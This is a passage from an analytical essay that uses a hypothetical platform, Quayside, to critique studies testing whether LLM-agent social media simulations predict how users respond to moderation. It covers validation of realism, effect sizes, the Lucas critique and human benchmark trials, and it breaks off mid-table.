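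Bouleimen and colleagues point out that an error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% that people often treat as a pass in Turing's original test. In a choice between two threads, however, a perfect imitation would produce an error rate of 50%. If each participant either recognised the human thread or guessed, and k is the share of cases in which they recognised it, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.61,

which gives k = 0.22. So participants could really tell the difference in about a fifth of cases, or 12% for Llama and 32% for GPT-4o.

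This is a good result for the models, but the test covered only the wording. The researchers copied the number of comments, their approximate length and the pattern of who replied to whom from the real thread. A moderation policy is supposed to change these things, for example by making someone cancel a reply or ending a quarrel early. The threads were also about everyday subjects such as food and sport, so we learn little about how convincingly the models insult each other.

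Quayside can learn more from how participants recognised the artificial threads than from the cases they got wrong. When asked how they did it, the 58 most accurate participants mostly mentioned style (82.5% of answers), followed by content (49.1%) and format (17.5%). They found the artificial comments too formal and polite, and thought the agents agreed with other users too readily. Agents that behave this way would start few arguments, so Quayside would have little to moderate in the simulation.

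Several of the papers in Larooij and Törnberg's review used a language model instead of human judges. This is cheaper, but the model may well share the faults of the agents it is judging. A model that tends to write overly polite replies, for example, may not mark them down.

### Matching text and matching totals

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, which replicates Voat's technology forum, is one of the few studies to apply several of these checks to the same simulator. The researchers ran a 30-day simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 real 30-day periods on the forum. The simulation's average toxicity came close to Voat's.

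When the researchers grouped the threads by topic, 99.6% of the simulated topics had a counterpart on Voat. But they had given the agents links that Voat users had shared and a list of technology interests, so the agents could hardly have discussed anything else. The measure also doesn't count real topics that are missing from the simulation. A typical run had 24 topics and the sample of real threads had 140, so a simulation could score 100% and still leave out most of what people talked about.

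The totals are more informative.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in 30 days | 610 | 591 |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Opening posts written by the busiest 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairs of users who interacted repeatedly, as a share of connected pairs | 5.9% | 8.7% |

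The researchers count a measure as matching if the 99% confidence intervals for the simulation and for Voat overlap. Users, daily active users and opening posts pass, while comments and thread length fail. This standard is lenient, since daily active users pass even though the simulation had 14% more of them than Voat, and a direct comparison of the two averages, calculated from the published intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers advise treating overlap as rough agreement. They had also set the population's growth and the agents' posting rates from samples of Voat, so a match in these totals mostly confirms that the calibration worked.

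The figures in the last two rows were not fitted as directly, and they match much less well. Banning the busiest 1% of users would have removed about 30% of opening posts on Voat, but about 5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that each agent could take at most ten actions per activation. Another is that agents had no memory beyond the few comments that fitted into their prompts, which may explain why the same two agents rarely met again.

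The simulated quarrels also did not escalate. Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but after adjusting for that difference, the researchers found no rise in toxicity deeper in a thread. A simulator in which anger does not build up could understate how much the warning reduces retaliation, even if its daily totals match the real platform's.

Thirty runs show which of these differences are stable, but not how much the results depend on the chosen settings, so the researchers varied some settings separately in shorter runs. Giving the agents neutral profiles cut average toxicity by 47%, so the close match in average toxicity reflects how the researchers wrote the profiles as much as how people on Voat behave.

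### When a test finds no difference

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, tested digital twins, which are agents they built from a survey of 204 people in the United States about their background, values and habits. People and agents saw the same snapshots of a social media feed, with 30 posts, and could like, share or comment on each. The intervals in this table are calculated from the differences and test statistics the researchers report.

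| Action | People minus agents, per post | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | +2.17 | 0.19 | −1.1 to +5.4 |
| Comments | −1.87 | 0.30 | −5.4 to +1.7 |
| Shares | +0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0 to +1.6 |

The differences in likes and comments were not statistically significant, but this does not justify Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the agents closely mirror human engagement. The data on likes are equally compatible with no difference and with people giving four more likes per post than the agents. By the same reasoning, a worse study with fewer participants would have been better evidence of realism, because its p-values would probably have been higher.

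To show equivalence, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. If Quayside could tolerate a difference of one like, comment or share per post, *MOSAIC*'s agents would fail on all three. They might pass in a larger study, since wide intervals are a sign of too little data rather than bad agents.

Averages can also hide large errors. If people give a joke ten likes and an insult two, while agents do the reverse, both groups average six likes per post and the test finds no difference. The test also ignores the pairing of people with agents, which was the most valuable part of the design. Each person and the corresponding agent had reacted to the same posts, so the researchers could have checked whether they liked the same ones. A comparison of group averages can't show this, although Liu and colleagues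 present it as evidence that agents can model individuals accurately.

The researchers broke the results down by age, religion, income and other traits. In 14 of 52 subgroups, people and agents differed significantly on at least one of the three actions. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, about seven subgroups would show a significant difference by chance, so some of the 14 are probably real. The researchers suggest that agents do better for groups that are common in the training data. But in a small subgroup, a real difference can also go undetected because there are too few members.

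### Missing the problem that moderation addresses

Liu and colleagues built *MOSAIC* to test ways of curbing false news, so its operational validity depends mainly on how false news spreads in it. Studies of people have found that false news spreads faster and further than true news, but the simulation did not reproduce this pattern. With GPT-4o and no fact-checking, agents shared true posts 0.19 times each on average and false posts 0.04 times. Liu and colleagues report this result and offer two explanations: agents may pass over posts whose truth they doubt, and companies train commercial models to avoid spreading harmful content. The agents therefore mostly lacked the tendency to share false news that fact-checking is supposed to counteract, and the comparison of their likes and comments with those of 204 people had not revealed this.

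The simulation then compared three kinds of fact-checking with no fact-checking. In one, a separate language model acted as an outside fact-checker and removed posts it confidently judged false. The effect on likes was very large.

| Model running the agents | Fact-checking | Likes per true post | Likes per false post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Outside | 5.9 | 2.0 |
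| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside | 22.3 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Outside | 15.0 | 2.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that moderation suppresses misinformation and increases engagement. For outside fact-checking, their counts support only the claim about engagement, since false posts received more likes with all three models (Claude, DeepSeek, and GPT-4o without web search). With community notes, which let agents add corrections to posts, likes on false posts fell for Claude and DeepSeek but not for GPT-4o.

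It is hard to believe that real users would like true posts nearly 40 times as often because a platform hired a fact-checker. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents hold back when they are unsure what is true, but the conditions differed in more than the policy. When fact-checking was on, the software prompted agents to pay more attention to possible falsehoods, and community notes also gave them new actions to choose from. In the Claude run, the outside fact-checker did not catch a single false post, yet likes per true post rose more than fourteenfold, so the removal of false news cannot have caused the rise. COSMOS had a milder version of the prompting problem, since its prompt told warned agents to take past moderation into account.

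### Familiar patterns and a feed that people have tried

The simulator in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, by the two researchers who wrote the review of 35 papers, is deliberately minimal and does not aim to match a particular site. It has 500 agents with profiles from the American National Election Studies. Each agent's feed contains five posts from accounts it follows and five popular posts from other accounts. The researchers checked whether the simulation reproduced three familiar patterns, and averaged the results over five runs.

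The simulation reproduced all three patterns to some extent. About 92% of the links between agents of known allegiance joined members of the same party, a figure converted from the reported segregation index. Attention was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 for followers, where 0 means that every account has the same number and 1 that a single account has them all. Strong partisans had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one run it was 0.01.

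Checking for this kind of match rules out simulators that cannot produce the problem at all, such as *MOSAIC* in the case of false news. But a match does not show that the problem arises in the same way as on a real site. Larooij and Törnberg point out that, in agent-based models generally, different individual behaviours can lead to the same overall pattern. A simulator can also reproduce a pattern at the wrong strength. Their review notes that agents in OASIS, the large simulator described earlier, copied other users' likes and dislikes more strongly than people do.

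The researchers then tried six changes, in a more extreme form than a real platform would adopt.

| Change | Inequality of followers | Links across party lines | Advantage of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show newest posts first | Much lower | No increase | Larger |
| Demote popular posts | Lower | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Promote posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
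| Promote empathetic and reasoned posts | Slightly higher | Somewhat more | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Slightly higher | Little change | Little change |

The researchers conclude that the basic design of social media may be at fault, since the problems arise even without recommendation algorithms. The simulation does not quite support this, because an algorithm filled half of every agent's feed with popular posts. When the researchers replaced these with the newest posts, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The algorithm therefore accounted for a good part of the inequality in this simulation, though not for the division between parties.

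The newest-first feed is the most useful of the six changes for checking the simulator, because researchers have tried it on real people. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active while using them. The simulation could not have predicted this, because its agents had no way to get bored and leave, and nearly every recorded action was a post or a repost, with or without the algorithm. The simulation's researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out the user's experience.

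The other results are harder to compare. In the simulation, the chronological feed increased the advantage of strong partisans. On Facebook, it cut people's exposure to uncivil content by almost half, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, and Guess and colleagues found that people saw more from moderate friends. These results don't necessarily conflict, because strong partisans can be polite, and the simulation counted followers while the Facebook study examined what appeared in people's feeds. The Facebook users also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but their levels of polarisation did not change significantly.

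Interference between users also limits the comparison, because every simulated agent got the new feed, whereas most of the Facebook participants' friends kept the old one. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier simulation of news feeds, describes this limitation of trials on individual users. The Facebook experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the simulated fall in inequality. A fairer check would give the chronological feed to a small random share of the agents, let agents leave the platform, and record what the treated agents see. Since exposure to uncivil posts fell on Facebook, a rise among the treated agents would then count against the simulator.

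### Right totals from the wrong individuals

Agents can closely match people's behaviour as a group without behaving like people individually. The clearest demonstration comes from a game, not a social media site. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used agents to repeat a large experiment in which people had played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. A player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting for each neighbour who cooperated, and nothing for each neighbour who defected. The agents had the same networks and payoffs.

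The researchers tried nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. Its agents reproduced the general course of the human experiment, in which cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. On a regular grid, however, the agents cooperated less on average than people did, 29% of the time compared with 37%.

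On the grid, the agents differed from one another much less than people did. The standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 for people and 0.069 for agents. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spread was nearly right (0.158 for people and 0.148 for agents). But even on that network, simulated players who all chose at random, cooperating with a probability equal to the human average rate, matched the full human distribution more closely than the language model did.

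The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so, and the size of this effect depended on whether they had cooperated in the previous round themselves. The agents' likelihood of cooperating often changed more sharply with the number of cooperating neighbours. On the grid, agents that had just defected even became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the fluctuations in cooperation on the fixed networks became more like those among people, but the agents' reactions to their neighbours still differed from people's.

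A platform cares about totals and not about Dana, so it can reasonably ignore this as long as nothing changes. Suppose Quayside's users write 100 unprovoked insults a week and half of these draw an insulting reply, for a total of 150. A simulation in which agents write 150 unprovoked insults and never retaliate has the same total. If Quayside then hid insults from their targets, the real total would fall to 100, while the simulated one would stay at 150. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues make a similar distinction. Matching group totals may be enough to forecast those totals under similar conditions, but finding out how people respond to an intervention also requires getting individual differences and reactions right.

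Social media simulators are rarely checked this strictly. PolicySim compared its agents with real users one by one, but only on the type of action they took, and they matched about two thirds of the time. Quayside could run a better check with the logs it already has. It can calculate how often people answer an insult with an insult, how often they insult someone who has been civil, and how both rates differ between habitual offenders and everyone else. It can then decide how large a gap it will accept before calculating the same rates for its agents.

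## Checking that agents respond to the policy as people do

In the earlier example, Simulator A matched real users perfectly before the policy but still got the policy's effect wrong. A simulator that also comes fairly close to real users after the policy can make the same mistake, as in these invented figures.

| Insulting replies per 10,000 | Without warning | With warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
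| Real users | 500 | 470 | −30 |
| Simulator | 505 | 440 | −65 |
| Simulator's error | +5 | −30 | −35 |

The simulator is off by 1% without the warning and by 6% with it, yet it more than doubles the policy effect. If e₀ and e₁ are its errors in the two conditions, the error in the effect is

e₁ − e₀ = −30 − 5 = −35.

Good baseline realism keeps e₀ small but does not limit e₁, which Quayside cannot check before the launch.

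### Realism and effects in the same data

Researchers have usually checked either how closely simulated answers resemble people's or how well simulated effects match real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, checked both on the same simulated people. They used an international experiment that had assigned 59,508 participants from 62 countries to one of 11 interventions about climate change or to none. One intervention presented the scientific consensus, and another had participants write a letter to future generations. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100. They also did a task that earned up to eight planted trees, and Li and Ji converted the number of trees to the same scale as a measure of action.

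Li and Ji then simulated every participant with three language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt described the person's age, country, education, possessions and politics, and their estimate of the share of climate scientists who believed in human-caused climate change. It also included the text of any intervention the person had received. For comparison, they predicted the same answers with two simple regressions.

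| | Average error for one person | Average error in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ratio of the averages | 1.07 | 2.10 |

The language models predicted individuals nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors about effects were twice as large. This is because a wrong effect barely changes the average error for individuals. Suppose a model overstates an intervention's effect by 5 points. If it would otherwise have placed one treated person 30 points too high and another 30 points too low, its errors are now 35 and 25, which still average 30.

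The regressions had the advantage of being trained on human answers, but they had it in both columns. The human effects are also uncertain, because Li and Ji calculated them separately for each country and intervention, which leaves about 80 people in an average group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of 25 × √(2/80), or about 4 points. Even a perfect prediction would then miss the measured effect by about 3 points on average. Much of the regressions' error may therefore be noise in the human data, in which case the ratio of 2.10 understates how much worse the language models did.

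The same noise makes another finding less conclusive. Across countries, individual errors and effect errors correlated at only 0.10. For GPT, the ten countries with the smallest individual errors and the ten with the smallest effect errors shared three countries, while two random lists would share one or two. More precise human data might have shown a stronger relationship.

Li and Ji chose prompts for their realism by testing several on 5,093 people from the control group, so they could measure individual errors but not effects. The most realistic prompt added the actual answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. It gave all three models their lowest individual errors, but it made the effect errors larger in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Noise cannot easily explain these increases, which included a rise from 8.4 to 44.2 points in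 Claude's error for effects on action.

Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values and beliefs to a sense of obligation, and then to an answer. It did not consistently reduce individual errors, but it reduced effect errors in eight of the nine combinations. Before launch, Quayside has only the equivalent of control-group data, so if it judged the prompts by realism, as is usual, it would pick the first one. Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two more climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, and again found no consistent relationship between realism and accurate effects.

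### Agents that act on their attitudes

All three models made their largest errors on action. In the human data, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action, which fits the observation that people often don't act on their views. Among GPT's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt, even though Li and Ji had simulated beliefs and actions separately.

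Many people who insult someone on Quayside would probably agree that insults spoil a discussion, but post them anyway. If an agent's behaviour follows its attitudes too closely, a warning it agrees with will stop it too often.

The tight link can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the tightest link also had the smallest effect errors. Li and Ji also told GPT that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes. The error for action fell by 2 points for one intervention, barely changed for another and rose by 8 points for a third.

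Li and Ji also edited the text of these three interventions. One version only paraphrased it, another removed the persuasive content, and another argued the opposite. GPT's estimates for belief and policy support generally moved in the direction of the argument, while those for action followed no clear pattern. Quayside could test its agents in the same way, with a paraphrased warning, a neutral notice and a message that encourages the user to post. If all three reduced insults equally, the agents would be reacting to the presence of a message rather than its content. A sensible pattern of responses would be reassuring, but as Li and Ji point out, it would not show that the size of the effect is right.

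The text of a policy may also change whom the model portrays, causing error. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that a simulated experiment is really an observational study, meaning a comparison of groups that may differ in more than the treatment. In its experiments, simulated users report their region, income, education, marital status and religion, among other things. Quayside could ask similar questions in both runs to see whether warned agents more often describe themselves as habitual offenders.

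### Newer models

Li and Ji used small, cheap models that were already old by the end of 2026, and did not fine-tune them. Two studies from November 2026 tested stronger models.

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, simulated participants in social science experiments and measured the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. On 25 effects, the estimates from leading general-purpose models differed from the human values by 1.25 to 3.90 on average. Even the smallest of these average errors is larger than 0.8, the d that researchers conventionally call a large effect.

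Part of the problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a treatment raises people's ratings by 0.3 on a seven-point scale and their standard deviation is 1.5, so d is 0.2. If agents also shift by 0.3 but have a standard deviation of only 0.2, their d is 1.5, even though the shift is exactly right. Ye and colleagues say simulations exaggerate standardised effects because agents' responses vary too little. Quayside would count insults without dividing by a standard deviation, so its error could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

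Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, Chiron, to reproduce the averages, spreads and effects published for 63 experiments. On studies left out of the training, its average error was 0.22. Kolluri and colleagues had left open whether fine-tuning improves estimates of effects. Chiron's results suggest that it can, at least when the model is trained directly to reproduce them.

The most encouraging evidence on effect size comes from asking models to forecast results directly, without simulating people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the preregistered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The results came out after the models' training data ended, so leakage is unlikely. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard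 deviations. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

Even this accuracy may be too low for moderation, where effects can be a tiny fraction of a standard deviation. In the control group of the Twitter trial, offensive replies per user had a standard deviation of 18.37, so the reduction of 0.40 replies was only 0.022 standard deviations. An error of 0.053 standard deviations would be almost one reply per user, or 16% of the control group's average, when the true effect was a 6.4% reduction. Forecasts of small effects may well have smaller errors, but Quayside would need to check this before relying on such a forecast.

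### Three ways to promote news

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to a social media feed and compared one of them with a human trial. The changes were meant to get agents to engage with news from reputable outlets. The study analysed 13,835 simulated users of X, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent received 20 feeds of 40 real posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

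| Feed | News posts per feed | News engagements per feed | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2.5 | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 4.5 | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as a celebrity's posts | 2.5 | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 2.5 | 1.62 | 40.8% |

As a human benchmark for the added posts, Li and colleagues used a trial, published by Yu and colleagues in 2024, that added news to real people's YouTube recommendations. The trial changed people's recommendations more than the simulation changed the agents' feeds, so the raw effects are not comparable. Li and colleagues therefore divided the rise in news's share of engagement (the effect) by the rise in its share of the feed (the dose), both in percentage points.

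| | Dose | Effect | Effect ÷ dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 18.30 − 6.31 = 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 6.22 − 1.29 = 4.93 | 7.62 − 1.07 = 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 11.15 − 1.29 = 9.86 | 12.05 − 1.07 = 10.98 | 1.11 |

The scale makes these values look closer than they are, although Li and colleagues call them closely aligned. Agents that chose posts at random would score 1, because news would make up the same share of their engagement as of their feed. People scored 0.36 above that level, while the agents scored 0.33 above it with two added posts and 0.11 above it with four. The run with four posts was the worse match, even though its dose was closest to the YouTube trial's.

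The human value is also less certain than its two decimal places imply. Yu and colleagues had reported a dose of 8.73 points, which would give 16.29/8.73 = 1.87. Li and colleagues sensibly recalculated the dose from the trial's data to cover the same users and days as the effect, but with the original figure the agents would have looked much less responsive than people. The outcomes also differ, since people watched videos and agents mostly liked, commented on or reposted text. The comparison does support the modest claim that adding news increases engagement with it among both agents and people.

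### Position in the feed and position in the prompt

Agents engaged with the two added posts about seven times as much when the posts appeared first and third. Li and colleagues conclude that moving news up may work better than adding more of it or changing its apparent source. The position effect is the largest in the study but also the least secure, because the researchers knew of no comparable human trial and the agents reacted to position in an extreme way.

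In the unchanged feed, 70% of all engagement fell on the first three of the 40 posts. A post in one of those places therefore received on average

(0.70/3) ÷ (0.30/37) ≈ 29

times as much engagement as a post further down. Agents engaged with 85% of ordinary posts in first place, but with only 0.7% of posts in eleventh place or lower. What the post contained made little difference at the top, where ordinary posts received 0.99 actions each and news posts 0.94.

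People also pay most attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it and stop at whatever catches their eye. The model receives all 40 posts as one block of text, and language models are known to use information in a long input unevenly, depending on where it appears. In this simulation, a post's place in the feed was also its place in the prompt, so the results cannot show whether the preference for top posts is realistic or a quirk of the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution about the size of the effect. A further test could number the posts by rank but list them in random order. If engagement then followed the order of the text rather than the numbers, the effect would be an artefact.

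Builders can also create a position effect. The prompt in another simulator, described below, makes agents more likely to engage with posts higher in the feed. Either kind of position effect would distort a test of reduced visibility. If Quayside moved insults from first place to eleventh, agents like those of Li and colleagues would almost stop reacting to them. Simulated quarrels would die out, and the policy would look very successful whatever real users did.

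### A voting message with a known effect

In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) chose a policy whose effect on people was already known. They rebuilt the 2010 Facebook voting experiment mentioned earlier. Their 20,000 agents had profiles from American census data and connections from a real Twitter network, and ran on different versions of GPT-4.1. One message only urged agents to vote. A "social" message also gave the number of users who planned to vote and named some whom the agent followed.

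| | Facebook users | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Effect through other users, relative to the direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The simulation correctly ranked the social message above the plain one, but that is only one comparison, and the Facebook result is so well known that it was probably in the models' training data. The direct effect was ten times too large, and the spread from user to user was far too weak relative to it. If Quayside's simulator had the same faults, it would overestimate how many people heed the warning and underestimate how far the resulting calm spreads to others.

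Shirani and Bayati offer several explanations. The agents saw the message over 30 simulated days, while Facebook's users saw it only on election day. The agents also had no life outside the platform. Shirani told Kwok (2025), in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, that agents give their full attention to what they see, while a person may read a friend's post about a football match and forget the election. The weak spread might reflect the agents' lack of close relationships, such as a marriage in which one partner sees the other vote.

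The prompts probably contributed too. Agents saw the message directly above a question about how likely they were to vote. On election day, the final prompt reminded each agent of its last answer and asked whether it had voted, "considering" that answer. Intentions and turnout could hardly have diverged with this prompt, though Shirani and Bayati take the similar results for the two as a sign that stated intentions are a reliable guide to agents' behaviour. Li and Ji found that their models' output exaggerated the link between attitudes and actions, and the prompts in this experiment create such an exaggerated link.

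### What people did when platforms moderated them

Climate messages, news and voting are only substitutes for moderation. Researchers have also measured how moderation itself affects real users, and those measurements could serve as benchmarks for a simulator.

The Twitter trial provides several results to compare a simulator with, besides the overall fall of 6.4%. Katsaros and colleagues report that people sent 69% of the replies that triggered the prompt unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. A simulator in which half of the agents cancel would fail this comparison. The cancellation rate was 11% at the first prompt and fell with each further one. Surprisingly, people who went on to receive five or more prompts reacted to their first much as everyone else did. The prompt also seems to have affected later behaviour, since 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group than in the control group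 wrote a fifth offensive reply. Ideally, a simulator would match all of these results, because it could reproduce the 6.4% fall even if its agents responded to the prompt differently from people.

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a trial on r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers. The trial was published in a journal in 2019. For 29 days, software posted the community's rules as a comment at the top of some of 2,190 discussions. Moderators did not know which discussions had the notice when they decided what to remove. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules in discussions without the notice. The notice raised this by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers'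 comments by 70%.

Together, the two effects could leave moderators with more work. If newcomers posted 100 comments without the notice, moderators would remove about 47. With the notice, newcomers would post 170 comments and moderators would remove about 39% of them, or 66. Matias notes that total removals may have risen, and can't tell whether the notice made people behave better or attracted better-behaved people. To reproduce these effects, a simulator would need to let agents decide whether to join a discussion. COSMOS could not reproduce them because its agents cannot stay silent.

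The evidence on removal comes from a non-randomised study of 412 million Facebook comments, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022). A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook usually hid the comment, so that people saw it only if they chose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, it usually deleted the comment and warned its author. The study used regression discontinuity, which compares comments just below and just above a threshold. These comments are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably an effect of the enforcement.

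Because users can report comments below the threshold and other systems can spare comments above it, the researchers divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in later rule-breaking) ÷ (jump in the share of comments deleted).

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the share of comments deleted by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, the effect of deletion would be −0.06/0.5 = −0.12. The actual result for first-time offenders was similar. Deletion reduced the number of their comments hidden or deleted in the following week by 0.117, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. It also reduced their posting that week by about a third. Four weeks after the deletion, the reduction in rule-breaking persisted, but the reduction in posting was no longer detectable.

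In threads that had 20 or fewer comments when Facebook stepped in, deletion also reduced later rule-breaking among participants whose own comments had not triggered it. The researchers found no significant effect in longer threads. The method measures effects only at the thresholds Facebook used, and it compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone.

Hiding content made almost no difference to later behaviour. Over the following week, first-time offenders committed an estimated 0.007 more violations (interval −0.011 to 0.026). This result is a particularly useful benchmark because agents that ignore everything below the top of a feed may fail to reproduce it. If a hidden insult drew no reply and the quarrel therefore ended, the simulation would show a clear benefit that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not find.

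Experiments that found no effect on people can also test whether agents are too obedient. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a mock platform. The messages included appeals to empathy and reputation, and one that tried to cool down negative emotions. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. If Quayside's agents became much kinder after reading the same messages, their response to the warning would deserve little trust.

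### Scoring a simulator against these results

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the results from Twitter, r/science or Facebook in a simulation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compares its agents only with ordinary activity on Voat. The COSMOS paper, *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, tests moderation but leaves it to others to compare the results with people's reactions. Verdolotti and colleagues include moderation outcomes in their validation procedure, but their agents do not run on a language model.

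Research on online shopping seems to be further ahead. *SimGym* (2026) describes agents that browse two versions of an online shop. It criticises earlier work for showing that agents can behave like shoppers but not that they can predict how shoppers will respond to a change, and it reports that its own agents reliably predict the results of A/B tests. Predicting the response to a change is the right test, although the evidence comes from the system's makers and a purchase is a simpler outcome than a quarrel.

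Quayside could begin with the Twitter trial, which is closest to its own plan. It would give its agents the prompt used in the trial and compare how many send, revise or cancel their replies with how many people did. Because the trial's results were probably in the model's training data, a mismatch would be more informative than a match, which could reflect recall and would be only weak evidence that the agents respond as people do.

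Quayside's records may contain a fairer benchmark. If the platform automatically removes threats above a certain classifier score, it can compare users whose posts scored just above that threshold with users whose posts scored just below it, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did. This would give Quayside an estimate of the effect on its own users that is in no model's training data. It could then run the same removals in the simulator, calculate the effect in the same way and check whether the simulated figure falls within the margin of error it set beforehand.

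## Human reactions that a short simulation leaves out

Past removals can show whether a simulator reacts correctly to a rule Quayside already has. But a new rule may also change people's habits in ways that records made under the old rule cannot show. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policies.

### Behaviour learned under the old rules

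Those models assumed that relationships in historical data, such as the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high, would survive a change of policy. Lucas pointed out that these relationships resulted from decisions people had made under the old policy. If a government permanently raised inflation to reduce unemployment, firms would come to expect the higher inflation and adjust their decisions, and the old relationship could break down.

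If people's behaviour f depends on their situation x and on the policy π, data collected under the old policy π₀ show only f(x, π₀), but forecasting behaviour under a new policy π₁ requires f(x, π₁). *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) extends this problem to any statistical model of economic behaviour.

Moderation has the same problem. Suppose Quayside wants to add a penalty to its warning by having software suspend anyone whom three users report on the same day. In its logs, 90% of reports concern real insults. If mistakes are independent, all three reports would be false only once in a thousand cases (0.1³). But those reports had almost no consequences, so users had little reason to file false ones. Under the new rule, three friends can get an opponent suspended by filing false reports, so the 90% figure no longer holds.

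Simulated users reflect sites' old rules because the model learned mostly from text that people wrote while those rules were in force. Fine-tuning can strengthen this effect. Huang and colleagues train PolicySim's agents to match existing platform data, which may make the agents more realistic before a policy change but more likely to keep old habits after it. PolicySim also uses feedback from the simulation to search automatically for better policies. If the agents in such a search could not leave the site, the search would not penalize policies that drive people away.

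*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that these agents are less exposed to Lucas's critique than older simulations, because they can reason about a changed environment instead of following fixed rules. This is a fair point, since an agent that knows about the three-report rule might well think of recruiting two friends. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) offers some support. In its pandemic simulation, agents that adapted their behaviour gave the lowest errors for infections and unemployment. However, one of the designs they outperformed also used a language model for every agent, so the advantage cannot come from flexible reasoning alone.

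The critique also matters less for small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy. Quayside's users could likewise be slow to notice a slight adjustment to the feed, but those who get a warning would notice it immediately.

### Leaving and moving elsewhere

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a community that ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist community. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, matched each regular member of these communities with a user of similar communities whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts.

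| | Members | Matched users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
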